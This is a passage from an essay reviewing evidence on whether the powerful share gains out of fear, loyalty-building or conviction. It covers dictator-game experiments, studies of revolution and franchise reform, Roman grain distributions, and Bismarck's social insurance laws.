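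Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people were just avoiding the effort of a click. They replaced the button with two folders that took the same effort to open, and also kept the choices secret from the experimenter. The share choosing the fair option still fell from 78% to 22%, though with only 27 dictators. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, found a smaller effect when they combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. They found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when the experimenter supplied the information. The effect is real, but the original experiment probably exaggerated its size.

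People in large organizations can often avoid learning how their decisions affect others. An executive who never asks how a rule change affects former employees can approve it with a clear conscience. Publishing what recipients actually get would remove this excuse, but it wouldn't change the behavior of people who know and don't care.

An audience tends to increase giving. Hoffman and colleagues found that dictators gave less as the experimenters made them more anonymous. *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera* studied shoppers in a mall who agreed to have their decisions filmed and shown on the internet. They gave a lot compared with dictators in other experiments, though some kept everything and others gave it all away. People who are willing to appear on camera may be more generous to begin with, so being filmed may not explain the whole difference.

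The conviction explanation allows that givers may also want to be honoured, but these results suggest that much giving depends on someone watching. A founder's announcement gets far more attention than the twentieth annual payment, which may be one reason promises quietly shrink.

### Richer and better-educated people

Most dictators in these experiments are students with little money and no power. A few researchers have recruited people who more closely resemble those who control large gains.

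Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015), in *Giving behavior of millionaires*, ran the games with Dutch bank clients who had at least €1 million in their accounts. The millionaires gave more to poor recipients than dictators had given in any previous study. They were also more generous when the recipients were powerless than when the recipients could punish a mean offer. The threat explanation predicts the opposite. A rich person may see a powerless stranger as someone to help and a stranger with a veto as someone to bargain with. But the sums were trivial to the millionaires, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would divide their fortunes.

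Studies of elite students have found less generosity. Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits compared 208 Yale law students, many of whom could expect to hold influential jobs, with a broad sample of Americans aged 40 and under. In some rounds, giving money away destroyed part of it, and in others it created more. If a dictator has $10 and the other person receives only 50 cents for each dollar given, a dictator who wants equal payments will give up $6.67, instead of the $5 they would give if nothing were lost. One who wants the largest total will give less.

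The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) reported that almost 80% of the Yale students cared more about the total than about equality, compared with just under half of the broad sample. The Yale students were also more likely than the broad sample to be simply selfish. Boston University reported that Berkeley undergraduates fell between the two groups, favouring the total over equality by roughly three to two. But they were selfish more often than the Yale students.

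The Yale students were Democrats by more than ten to one. Fisman and Markovits argued in Slate (2015) that American elites of both parties place little value on economic equality, and that this explains why the government has done so little about inequality. A critic at The Volokh Conspiracy replied that someone can play to win in a game or a market and still vote for redistribution, as George Soros does, and doubted that the American public is as egalitarian as the argument requires. The first objection is fair, but the measure seems to reflect more than how people play the game, since it helped predict how they would vote and which of the Yale students would go on to work for nonprofits. Still, law students are only the future elite, and The Practice rightly called the larger conclusion debatable.

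In *Why do the rich oppose redistribution*, Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2019) recruited 465 Americans who were already rich, in the top 5% by income or financial assets, and 417 from the rest of the population. Each participant saw two online workers who had done the same job, one of whom was due to receive $6 and the other nothing, and could move money between them. The participants' own money was never at stake, so the experiment measured what they thought was fair, not how much they were willing to give up.

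When the better worker had earned the $6, rich participants moved 23.8% of it to the other worker and everyone else moved 26.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. When luck also played some part, the figures were 27.4% and 32.9%. The gap was widest when luck alone decided who got the money. Rich participants were more likely than others to think the lucky worker should keep it.

But the same people said they were more willing than others to give to good causes, and reported donating a larger share of their income. They also wanted lower taxes on top incomes and large estates, while the rest of the sample was content with the top income tax as it was. This suggests that generous owners may not agree to binding devices, since a rich person can be glad to give and still object to a rule that takes the decision away. The donations are self-reported, and opposition to taxes that fall mainly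 on the rich may be partly self-interest, although views about fairness in the experiment were correlated with views about tax.

The source of the money mattered here too. *Wealthy Americans and redistribution* (Cohn, Jessen and colleagues, 2023), the published version, finds that people who had become rich in their own lifetimes were especially accepting of inequality, while those born rich had much the same views as the general public. The cause is unclear. Becoming rich may persuade people that the rewards are fair, or people who already think so may be more eager to become rich. In either case, heirs might be somewhat more open to redistribution than founders, which is a small reason to think sharing could survive a change of owner.

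Research on MBA students agrees with the Yale results. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking*, found that these students were much less willing to redistribute when doing so wasted money, and were about ten times as sensitive to this cost as representative samples of Americans. They also tolerated inequality that came from luck, and were less likely than the broader population to believe strictly that people should keep what they earn and share what they gain by luck. Such people may therefore withdraw support from a sharing scheme that looks wasteful, even if they don't object to its aims.

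### From one decision to many years

The experiments show that many people will give something to a stranger who can't force them to. It's much harder to infer from this how a ruler or a company would behave, partly because even the "high stakes" are small next to a year's profits. List points out that people rarely send anonymous cash to strangers in everyday life, where nobody has set up the situation to invite it. The boards and ministers who decide for companies and governments are also dividing other people's money, and can lose their jobs for giving away too much of it.

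Almost all of these studies end within an hour, so they provide very little evidence about whether sharing lasts. *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* (Brosig-Koch, Riechmann and Weimann, 2017) is an exception because its participants returned several times to make the same kinds of decisions. Concern for others explained many of the choices at first, but sharing declined each time, and by the final session pure selfishness could explain most choices. Most of the participants whose behaviour stayed the same throughout had been selfish from the start.

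## Statistical tests of why governments extended votes, pensions and schools

Governments, unlike players in a dictator game, are rarely free of threats, and few rulers wrote down how threatened they felt. Researchers who study real reforms therefore mostly measure fear indirectly, using visible events such as a revolution in a neighbouring country or a riot near a polling place. If these events coincide with reform for some other reason, researchers can conclude that fear mattered when it didn't.

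### Revolutions abroad and votes at home

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries to test whether the threat of revolution led governments to extend the vote. A revolution in Paris could make a Danish king fear that he might be next, and nothing the Danes did had caused it. In March 1848 Frederick VII of Denmark followed the daily advance of revolution across Central Europe, then promised a wider vote to the crowd outside his palace.

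Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main tests on the 16 largest. Some of their measures gave more weight to events in countries that were nearby or spoke a related language. They tracked the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries and recorded when each reform happened in a wider group of 21.

One extra revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a reform. For a country with a 5% chance of reform in an ordinary year, that would raise the chance to about 8.4%. Aidt and Jensen also report a long-run effect of about 30 percentage points, but this follows from their equation only if the extra revolution recurs every year, so the two-point estimate is a better guide to a single revolution.

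Liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. To check, Aidt and Jensen counted the liberal and radical writers from each country who were living at home or abroad each year, using a list of 371 people that includes John Stuart Mill and Victor Hugo. The estimated effect of revolutions didn't shrink when they accounted for this count. Having more writers was associated with a wider vote, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is one of the few attempts to test directly whether conviction drove reform, but it is rough because the number of writers is weak evidence of what kings and ministers believed.

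A harder problem is that all European countries were exposed to the same revolutions at the same time. Fixed differences between countries and between years account for 98% of the variation in the simplest measure, so researchers using it can barely separate the effect of the 1848 revolutions from that of anything else that happened across Europe that year. Weighting the revolutions by distance leaves more variation, and the result still holds, though less precisely. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports a similar link in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, which makes a purely European coincidence less likely.

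### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck tested whether fear of local unrest affected the English election of 1831, which was in effect a referendum on the bill that became the Reform Act of 1832. The House of Commons had approved the bill in March by 302 votes to 301, and the Whigs, who supported it, needed a solid majority to take it further. Since the previous election, farm labourers had rioted across the countryside on an unprecedented scale. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of these "Swing riots" and counted how many took place within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies.

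Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the Whigs' share of a constituency's seats, after controlling for earlier results there. The Whigs' overall share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, but they also say that the riots raised the share to 48.1%, which would be nearer two-fifths of the rise.

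Two checks support them. The riots don't predict the result of the 1830 election, which came before most of the rioting, and riots 50 to 75 km away had no detectable effect. But riots might have broken out where opinion was already moving towards reform. Aidt and Franck therefore used the walking distance from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began. Rioting spread along the roads, so places near Sevenoaks tended to have more of it whatever their politics. Using only the part of the rioting that distance explains, they found an effect two to five times as large as in the simple comparison.

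This method fails if distance from Sevenoaks affected votes in some other way. Sevenoaks is close to London, for example, and London's newspapers may have spread support for reform. Aidt and Franck allowed for links to London and types of farming, but nobody can rule out every such channel. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, reanalysed the evidence and attributed the larger estimates to the mistaken assumption that the effect of riots was linear and the same everywhere. Saiegh concludes that the evidence doesn't support the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill, or that fear of revolution moved the voters. The simple comparison doesn't depend on the disputed method, but it is the most exposed to the objection that riots and reform had a common cause.

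Even if Aidt and Franck are right, the labourers who rioted didn't get the vote. The Act gave it to better-off householders and tenants. Whig leaders had wanted to enfranchise these people long before the riots, partly on principle and partly because they expected them to support aristocratic Whig rule. Acemoglu and Robinson allow for this in a variant of their theory, in which the elite can protect itself by winning over the middle class, whose leadership the poor would need. The people who create the pressure can therefore be quite different from the people who benefit.

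The reform seems to have become harder to reverse once it was in place. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that people in newly represented areas sent more petitions afterwards, partly because they had organized more groups and societies. A later government that tried to take the vote back would therefore have faced better-organized opponents than before the reform.

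### Rulers who miscalculated

Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake*, which attributes most democratizations to rulers' errors, can seem to refute both studies. Treisman used more than 2,000 sources to summarize 270 episodes since 1800, and judged how well each theory fitted each episode. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory probably fits about 5% of cases, most clearly South Africa in 1994, and Lizzeri and Persico's fits about 2%.

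Yet historians mention mass unrest before 75% to 84% of these democratizations. Rulers rarely responded with a calculated concession. Often the protesters overthrew the ruler and the successors introduced democracy, or the unrest was about a lost war or a stolen election and had little to do with money. So Aidt and Jensen's findings are compatible with Treisman's. Aidt and Jensen measured whether reform becomes more likely after a shock, while Treisman asked what the ruler was trying to do.

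Treisman's method is open to hindsight bias, because calling a choice a mistake means judging that another choice would have served the ruler better. An assistant who recoded 14 of the cases without seeing Treisman's answers agreed on which ones involved mistakes, but both worked from the same sources. The sample also contains only countries that became democratic, so it leaves out frightened rulers who successfully bought off or crushed their opponents.

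In 8% to 12% of cases, rulers made the mistake of conceding partial reforms to strengthen the regime and then lost control of what followed, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen (2015), in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*, studied an earlier concession, Russia's emancipation of the serfs in 1861. They compared peasant disturbances before and after the reform and found a large increase among the former serfs, the opposite of what the reformers had intended. They attribute it partly to disappointment with the terms and with how the nobility carried them out. Their evidence can't show whether the unrest would have been worse if serfdom had continued, but it weakens the assumption, common in models of threat, that concessions calm the people who receive them.

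### Pensions for a regime's supporters

In *The Autocratic Welfare State* (2017), Knutsen and Rasmussen examined 140 countries, with records going back to the 1880s, and found that autocracies were just as likely as democracies to have old-age pensions, though autocratic schemes covered less of the population. This suggests that democracy is not the main reason governments provide for the old. Autocracies with pensions were also less likely to collapse than those without.

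Knutsen and Rasmussen interpret pensions as a benefit for the groups whose support the regime most needs. A pension suits this purpose because, unlike a one-off bonus, it promises income for decades. The narrow coverage fits the loyalty explanation better than it fits goodwill, since a ruler who wanted to help the old would have little reason to leave out the poorest of them. The link between pensions and regime survival is harder to interpret, because a well-organized regime may be better both at running a pension scheme and at staying in power, without the first causing the second.

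Pensions granted by autocrats are also less secure than this theory suggests. According to *Domestic Financial Intermediaries, Dictatorship, and Social Spending* (2024), authoritarian rulers, unlike democratic governments, have often cut social spending and welfare programmes for the poor, even at the risk of discontent. The paper argues that the outcome depends on how dictators deal with the bankers and financiers in their ruling coalition. A scheme that protects core supporters may last for decades while the same government cuts benefits for everyone else, so a study that records only whether a country has a pension law will miss many of these cuts.

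### Fear of Bolshevism after 1917

The best evidence on how the threat of revolution affects social policy comes from the years after the Russian Revolution. In January 1919 Leon Trotsky invited radical parties and unions from selected countries to Moscow to found the Communist International (Comintern), which aimed to spread revolution. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen 2022) used the invitations as a sign of which governments had most to fear. The Bolsheviks had picked groups they considered truly revolutionary, and local elites learned from the invitations which groups those were.

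Across 87 countries, the legal working week in 1919 was about 11 hours shorter where Moscow had invited somebody. Part of this gap comes from countries with no law on working hours, which Rasmussen and Knutsen counted as having a 72-hour week, so they also looked at new laws. In a simple comparison of 146 countries, about 43% of those with an invitation passed a law cutting working hours in 1919, against about 2% of the rest. Industrial workers in the invited countries also gained coverage under roughly one and a half more welfare programmes, on a scale where no country had more than five.

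Other events might also explain the gap. By 1919, soldiers had come home from a world war, socialists had entered several governments, and the new International Labour Organization was campaigning for a 48-hour week. When Rasmussen and Knutsen controlled for army size, the gap was still 10 hours, and it was similar when they controlled for membership of the labour organization. They also repeated the test using various earlier years as false dates for the invitations, and found no comparable effect.

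The main weakness is that most of the invitations went to Europe, and outside Europe the effect is indistinguishable from zero once the analysis allows for lasting differences between countries. Trotsky also had good reason to invite groups from places where reform was already likely. Rasmussen and Knutsen tried to address this by predicting the invitations from the signatories of a radical socialist declaration made in 1915, before the revolution. The estimated effect grew, but strong radical movements in 1915 could have influenced later policy in many ways besides an invitation to Moscow.

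*Bolshevik Origins of Social Policies*, by Rasmussen and Knutsen, examines motives directly in Norway. The country stayed neutral in the First World War, so its government had no returning soldiers to reward. Parliament rejected an eight-hour day before the war and again in 1915, then passed it unanimously in 1919, after the Labour Party joined the Comintern. The paper quotes the leader of the employers' federation admitting that it had to give up "some of our old principles". A Conservative minister later described old-age pensions as "policy aimed at the preservation of society". Politicians' words are weak evidence of motive by themselves, but the archives contain similar statements from police, officers and employers.

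By 1923 or 1924 the fear had passed. The eight-hour day survived, and so did a new electoral system that gave the socialists a fairer share of seats. But parliament dropped the promised reforms it hadn't yet enacted, including plans to bring firms into social ownership. This is close to what the commitment problem predicts, except that an ordinary law was enough to make the shorter working day last, even though the people who passed it kept most of their power.

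In the wider sample, the gap in working hours between invited and uninvited countries was three hours in 1916, six in 1917 and twelve in 1919. It was still twelve in 1923, then narrowed slowly to between three and five hours in 1989. The narrowing seems to come mainly from uninvited countries catching up, so it isn't evidence that governments lengthened working hours again. Rasmussen and Knutsen find that the gap lasted where new communist parties had formed, and argue that these parties kept up the pressure long after the original panic. The gap's long survival therefore doesn't show that the benefit lasted after the threat had gone.

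### Schools that came before the vote

Most governments built primary schools before poor people could use the vote to demand them. *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (Paglayan 2021) uses data on 109 countries over 200 years to compare enrolment before and after democratization with the trend in countries where the regime hadn't changed. On average, democratization had little or no effect on primary enrolment. State-run primary schooling had emerged about a century earlier, and in three-quarters of the countries that democratized, most children already had access to it. Democracy could expand schooling in the remaining quarter, where most children lacked access.

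An average close to zero can hide gains in a few countries, and enrolment doesn't measure what children learned or how much governments spent per child. Still, the result fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that schooling expanded after the vote did, as it did in England.

The investment explanation is that undemocratic rulers wanted schools to produce skilled workers. Paglayan (2022) argues in *Education or Indoctrination?* that they wanted obedient subjects. In this account, internal violence convinces elites that they can't keep order with soldiers alone, so they send children to schools that teach them to respect the state. This is a version of the threat explanation in which schooling is meant to remove the threat by changing what the next generation wants.

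If rulers wanted skilled workers, state schooling should have spread as industry came to need them, whereas if they wanted obedience, it should have spread after civil wars and uprisings, even in farming countries. Prussia's absolute monarchs took charge of primary schooling well before Prussia had much industry, while Britain, the first industrial country, did not do so until 1870. This timing favours obedience as the original motive. Galor and Moav's evidence from the 1902 reform concerns a later period, when employers needed more from their workers. Governments quite possibly built schools to keep order and later had reason to improve them because of industry's needs.

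Schooling can also have effects the government did not intend, because a child who learns to read the catechism can read a political pamphlet. The government's motive therefore matters less to recipients of schooling than to recipients of cash, although it affects who controls the curriculum and how much they leave out.

### What happened when the Soviet threat faded

The end of the Cold War ought to be the best available test of whether shared gains last. Rasmussen and Knutsen cite Obinger and Schmitt (2011) and Sant'Anna and Weller (2020) for the view that competition between East and West encouraged generous social policy on both sides, as governments tried to strengthen their support at home. If so, Western governments should have become less generous after 1989, most of all in countries where communism had looked most attractive or most dangerous.

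Inequality rose in many rich countries in the late twentieth century, but in the United States and Britain the rise began around 1980, when the Soviet Union still looked permanent. Computers, trade with low-wage countries, weaker unions and lower taxes on top incomes could each have raised inequality without any change in what the rich feared. Some of these causes are also hard to separate from that fear. Unions, for example, may have weakened partly because employers no longer worried about what would replace them.

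Welfare spending is also hard to interpret, because ageing populations and unemployment raise it even when benefits become no more generous. Total spending can grow while each pensioner or unemployed worker receives less. A fair test would compare the benefit due to the same kind of person before and after 1989, in countries that had been more and less exposed to communism. Even then, the Soviet collapse reached every country at once, the same difficulty Aidt and Jensen faced with 1848. Rasmussen and Knutsen's series on working hours stops in 1989, just when the original threat disappeared.

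There is reasonable evidence that Western elites shared more in the years around 1919 because they feared communism. It is plausible, but much less well supported, that the end of that fear led them to share less. The theory doesn't predict a sudden collapse in benefits once the threat had gone, because the laws, voters and unions that had grown up under it were still there to protect those benefits.

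Haggard and Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change*, find that conflict between elites and masses over distribution drove less than a third of reversions to authoritarian rule. Elites who concede democracy only under pressure might be expected to reverse it when the poor start to redistribute, but democracies fail for many other reasons. People can lose the vote in a coup that has little to do with taking away their benefits.

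### Threat, investment and quiet years

These studies support the threat explanation more than the investment explanation for votes and labour laws. Reforms cluster after revolutions and radical mobilization, and the Norwegian elites gave fear as their reason. The evidence on schools is more mixed, and loyalty is the best fit for pensions in autocracies. The investment explanation has more support where rulers needed soldiers. Aidt and Jensen find some evidence that war led to wider voting rights, although Rasmussen and Knutsen find that the size of the army explains little about working hours.

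The comparison isn't entirely fair to the investment explanation, because the usual methods detect panics well but are poor at detecting gradual changes of interest. A riot has a date, so researchers can check whether reform followed it. Employers' need for literate workers grows over decades, so controlling for each country's lasting features and steady trends also removes much of the variation in that need.

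A reform in a quiet year is not evidence of goodwill either. The Netherlands had no violent revolution in 1848, but its leaders had been watching the revolutions in France, Germany and Austria. A researcher who counted only Dutch riots would record a reform without a threat. The better rulers are at anticipating trouble, the less trouble there is to record. If a government gives way whenever it thinks the risk of revolt has reached 10%, and giving way removes the risk, its most successful concessions will all look voluntary. Rulers may also have acted to please supporters, by mistake, or under foreign pressure, which *Democracy by Mistake* finds behind some deliberate democratizations.

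To show that a government acted from conviction, a study would need cases where the recipients could not rebel, vote, or work or fight for the government, then or in the foreseeable future, and where the benefit continued anyway. National statistics seldom count such people separately. Most of those who gained from these reforms were workers, soldiers, taxpayers or parents of workers, and governments had several selfish reasons to care about them.

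## Rulers who provided for their subjects: Rome and Bismarck's Germany

Rome's rulers distributed cheap or free grain to citizens for nearly six centuries, and the social insurance that Otto von Bismarck's government introduced in Germany in the 1880s still operates. Statistical studies can show when governments began to provide for people, but they rarely follow one scheme through many changes of ruler. These two cases can't show how often such schemes survive, but they are better evidence than those studies of what can keep a scheme going after its founders and their reasons for starting it are gone.

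### Grain for the citizens of Rome

In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus, a tribune elected by the common people, passed a law that let every citizen living in Rome buy a monthly ration of grain at a fixed low price. The dictator Sulla abolished the distributions in 81 or 80 BC. According to the timeline in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Julius Caesar and the Fall of the Roman Republic* (2016), two consuls restored them for a limited number of people in 73 BC, Cato the Younger added recipients in 62 BC, and the tribune Clodius made the grain free in 58 BC.

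The grain ration was five modii a month, or about 35 kg. Virlouvet (1995), in *Tessera Frumentaria*, points out that this was not enough to feed two people. Roman writers such as Juvenal despised the recipients as a mob whose support politicians and emperors could buy with food. Virlouvet, following earlier research by Denis van Berchem, thinks they were closer to average citizens, men who worked in the city and used the grain to help feed their families.

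Rushmer finds in *Fruits of Empire* that most of the known grain laws came from politicians outside the populist camp, which suggests that winning votes was not their only purpose. The senatorial establishment fought hard against proposals to hand out land but mostly left the grain system alone. Rushmer argues that it did so because a steady food supply made Rome easier to govern. Senators probably also found the grain system easier to accept because much of the grain came from the provinces, whereas land reform threatened their own estates.

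Julius Caesar cut the number of people receiving grain from 320,000 to 150,000 and made that the maximum, according to *Reform of the Distribution of Corn*, a passage from Theodor Mommsen's nineteenth-century history of Rome. Those who stayed on the list seem to have kept the same five modii.

Augustus, the first emperor, raised the number of grain recipients to about 200,000, in a city that may have had close to a million inhabitants. But he had also considered ending the distributions for good, because he believed that people who relied on them neglected farming. In *The Life of Augustus*, Suetonius quotes him as saying that he kept them because he felt sure "they would one day be renewed through desire for popular favour". Sulla's abolition had indeed lasted less than ten years. An emperor who stopped the grain would have given every rival an easy way to win supporters, so Augustus had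 a reason to continue even if he neither cared about the recipients nor feared them.

The recipients had some influence over how the grain was distributed. Augustus planned to hand out four months' grain at a time, so that people would lose fewer working days, but Suetonius reports that he went back to monthly rations at their urgent request. He also wanted credit for feeding them. In *The Deeds of the Divine Augustus*, his own record of his reign, he boasts that he took charge of the grain supply during a severe shortage and ended the people's fear within days, at his own expense.

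The original political reason for the grain was to win poor citizens' votes. Politicians no longer needed those votes once the Senate took over the election of magistrates under Augustus's successor, Tiberius, but the distributions went on for another four centuries. The recipients could still riot. *Food Provisioning and Social Control in Ancient Rome* quotes the historian Christophe Badel, who describes the food rioters as people "from the world of the shop" rather than the starving. They were much like Virlouvet's typical recipients. Tiberius said in public that neglecting the grain supply would ruin the state.

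Later emperors added to the ration. Septimius Severus gave out olive oil, and Aurelian, who ruled from 270 to 275, added pork and wine. Virlouvet thinks that daily bread also replaced the monthly grain under Aurelian. Aurelian probably ended the alimenta, a separate scheme that had supported poor children across Italy since about AD 98. The children presumably needed help at least as much as the shopkeepers of Rome did, but they were scattered and nobody had reason to fear them. Aurelian may have been unable to pay for both schemes, but his choice to keep the ration would still suggest that fear of unrest in Rome mattered more than need.

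The emperors also gave up less than the size of the scheme suggests. Egyptian farmers handed over grain as a tax, so much of the cost fell on people in the provinces who received none of the grain. A ruler can keep providing for one group for a very long time if another group bears the cost.

The distributions ended when the rulers could no longer get the grain. The Vandals took most of Roman North Africa in about 439, and the western empire lost most of its grain supply, although some distributions apparently continued until shortly before the empire fell in 476. *Study examines the food fallout from the Vandal sack of Rome* (2019) reports that manual workers in the Rome area had eaten imported wheat, olive oil and fish sauce, but lived mostly on plants such as beans and lentils after the middle of the fifth century. The idea that a ruler should feed Rome persisted after the western empire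 fell. Cassiodorus's *Variae, Book 5, Letter 35* records that in about 522 the Gothic king Theoderic ordered grain from Spain to relieve a famine in Rome, but the ship captains stole it and sold it in Africa.

Constantinople, the eastern capital, also had free bread until 618. By then the Persians held Egypt, and Pearse (2023), in *When did the free bread stop in Constantinople?*, concludes that the emperor Heraclius had little choice. Heraclius first charged every recipient a fee and soon stopped the bread altogether.

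### Gifts from rich citizens to their cities

Rich citizens of Greek and Roman cities paid for temples, baths, games and handouts of oil, grain or money. Historians call this euergetism, from the Greek word for benefactor. The gifts were formally voluntary, but other citizens expected them, and some public offices required their holders to spend their own money.

The French historian Paul Veyne made euergetism a subject in its own right in 1976. According to Domingo Gygax and Zuiderhoek in *Benefactors and the Polis*, Veyne thought that rich people gave to express their superiority and because they enjoyed using their wealth this way, not simply to keep the masses out of politics. His view is close to the conviction explanation, which includes the wish to be honoured. More recent historians put greater weight on what the recipients gave back, including statues, inscriptions and public applause.

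Zuiderhoek (2006), in *Citizens, elites and benefactors*, studied more than 500 gifts recorded in inscriptions from Roman Asia Minor (now Turkey). The gifts were smaller than the inscriptions suggest. Zuiderhoek estimates that a typical city's elite spent no more than a few per cent of their yearly income on them. Most gifts towards buildings covered only a part, such as some of a temple's columns. The cities could have paid for their normal services out of tolls, market dues and other revenue.

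If the cities didn't need the money, the gifts must have another explanation. Zuiderhoek argues that a few families were growing much richer and taking over city government, and that gifts helped ordinary citizens accept this. Their acceptance mattered because they still had a formal voice. Zuiderhoek notes elsewhere that cities kept issuing decrees in the name of "the council and people" well into the third century. High death rates also continually brought new families into the elite, and these families could use gifts to show that they belonged.

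The number of recorded gifts peaked around the middle of the second century, dipped, recovered for a while and then fell from about 220. Wen (2018), in *Communal dining in the Roman West*, finds that privately funded public meals in the western provinces also rose and declined within the first three centuries. Zuiderhoek attributes the fall in Asia Minor partly to the central government, which took more control of local affairs as the empire went through repeated crises. Local leaders then had less power to justify, and so less reason to give. Giving may have fallen less than the record suggests, because most of the evidence comes from inscriptions, and families may have stopped paying for those before they stopped giving.

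### Why the grain outlasted the gifts

Each benefactor decided separately what to give. A rich man's heir could give nothing without breaking a promise, and the other citizens had no agreed level of giving to hold anyone to. Some donors tried to make their giving continue after their death by setting up foundations. They typically left the city money, which it lent out at interest to pay for a regular festival or handout. This kept the family name in public view, but the payments depended on borrowers repaying and on officials looking after the capital.

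The grain, by contrast, came from a single giver whom everybody could identify, and it went in fixed rations to people named on a list. If an emperor had missed a month, up to 200,000 men would have known within weeks. These conditions suit a self-enforcing promise. The recipients had also come to regard the grain as theirs. Virlouvet notes that Roman lawyers used the term for a grain ticket to mean the right to public grain.

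However, fear of riots near the palace can't fully explain the distributions, because they continued in Rome from the late third century onwards, when emperors spent little time there. By then the scheme had officials, warehouses and contracts with shipowners, and people saw feeding Rome as part of an emperor's job. Abolishing it would have saved some grain, but the office would have lost some of its prestige.

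### What Bismarck's laws provided

All German men over 25, with a few exceptions, could vote for the Reichstag, the parliament of the empire founded in 1871. The Reichstag could block laws, but it couldn't dismiss Bismarck, who as chancellor answered to the emperor. Between 1883 and 1889 the Reichstag passed three insurance laws.

| Law | People covered | Benefits | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, 1883 | Manual workers outside farming | Doctors, medicine, and sick pay for up to 13 weeks at half the local wage or more | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third |
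| Accident, 1884 | The same group | Compensation for injuries at work, after the first 13 weeks | Employers |
| Old age and disability, 1889 | Workers who met strict conditions | Disability pensions, and old-age pensions from the age of 70 | Workers, employers and the Empire |

Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, and Triola (2025), in *Bismarck's Social Legislation*, say that workers paid two-thirds of the health contributions, although Horn and Kevins, in *Problem Pressure and Social Policy Innovation*, describe the shares as equal. Health insurance made up 89% of all spending under the reforms before 1890, so for the first few years workers were largely getting back their own contributions, and it isn't clear that the scheme moved any money from rich to poor. The government compelled employers to contribute and gave up very little of its own money. Workers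 still received better medical care, and research that Kersting cites finds that they lived longer as a result.

Bismarck had wanted the state to pay more. Under his original plan for accident insurance, lower-paid workers would have contributed nothing and the Empire would have covered the cost through a central office. He hoped this would make workers see themselves as pensioners of the state. The Catholic Centre Party, whose votes he needed, disliked central control. The Reichstag rejected the bill twice, and the version that passed had no subsidy and left administration to largely independent employers' associations.

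Horn and Kevins report that an official, Theodor Lohmann, wrote the 13-week waiting period into the accident bill without Bismarck's knowledge, partly in the hope that it would make further legislation unavoidable. Injured workers needed support during those weeks, and the sickness funds provided it, mostly with the workers' own money.

### Why the government acted

There is plenty of evidence that fear of socialism was a motive for Germany's social insurance. The socialists' share of the vote rose from 3.2% in 1871 to 9.1% in 1877. In 1878, after two attempts on the emperor's life, the government banned most of the socialist party's activities, although there was no clear evidence that the party had been involved. Its candidates could still stand for the Reichstag. Insurance was the more conciliatory part of the government's policy against socialism. In November 1884, Bismarck told the Reichstag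 that even the "modest progress" made in social reform would not exist if there were no social democrats and if many people were not afraid of them.

This is an unusually frank admission, though Bismarck was speaking of other people's fear as well as his own, and it suited him to remind deputies of it. The choice of recipients supports the admission, since the laws mainly helped industrial workers, who were the socialists' core voters, and did less for the working poor. Autocracies elsewhere have often been similarly selective with pensions. In 1881 Bismarck had said he wanted to create "a conservative mindset among the great mass of the dispossessed", which suggests that he hoped to gain loyalty as well as remove a threat.

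Large employers had other reasons to agree. An 1871 law made employers in some industries liable for accidents if the injured worker could prove fault, and reformers wanted stricter liability and more factory inspection. Horn and Kevins find that industrialists preferred insurance because it was cheaper and relieved the pressure on them to prevent accidents. Henry Axel Bueck, the chief executive of the main industrialists' association, supported the insurance laws for two decades, even though he correctly predicted that they would not win workers over to the state. He backed them as a business arrangement, although he later also praised them as a great work of civilization.

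Horn and Kevins stress how badly the older arrangements were failing. Local sickness funds were often hard to join, some ran out of money in a crisis, and workers who moved to another area could lose their benefits. Meanwhile, the number of people in dangerous jobs such as mining was growing fast. These pressures explain why parties that disagreed about almost everything else accepted the need for some kind of insurance, but they explain less well why Germany acted first. Triola repeats the historian Gerhard Ritter's objection that, by this reasoning, Britain should have had social insurance earlier because it industrialized earlier. Horn and Kevins accept that such pressures were not enough by themselves.

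Finally, many of those involved said that the state had a duty to provide. In 1881 Emperor William I told the Reichstag that people who couldn't work because of age or disability had "a well-grounded claim to care from the state", as translated in the Social Security Administration's *Otto von Bismarck*. Triola traces this idea to a German legal tradition that made the state responsible for general welfare, and to a group of economics professors who wanted the state to intervene on behalf of workers. But the professors also hoped to weaken the socialists, so their writings don't show whether the motive was duty or fear either. If duty had been the main motive, the scheme would more likely have given priority to the poorest.

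These explanations are more compatible than they seem. Fear of socialism is consistent with when the laws were passed and whom they covered, while employers' interests help explain why the government offered insurance instead of stricter safety rules. The laws might not have won a majority if the old funds had not failed.

### Did the laws weaken the socialists?

Kersting tested whether the health insurance law reduced the socialist vote, as Bismarck intended. The workers who gained insurance belonged to the class that was turning to socialism anyway, so comparing industrial districts with rural ones would not isolate the law's effect. But about 35% of manual workers in Prussia, by far the largest German state, already had health insurance through a firm, a guild or a local fund, and the law changed much less for them. Kersting assumes that all miners were already insured, and estimates that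 61% of workers in textiles and 18% in building and timber were. Two constituencies with equal numbers of workers could therefore gain very different numbers of newly insured people.

Kersting used an 1876 government survey of firms and other official records to estimate newly insured workers as a share of the population in each of Prussia's 229 constituencies. Kersting then tracked the vote through seven elections between 1874 and 1890, adjusting for each constituency's share of manual workers and Protestants and for local bans on socialist organizations.

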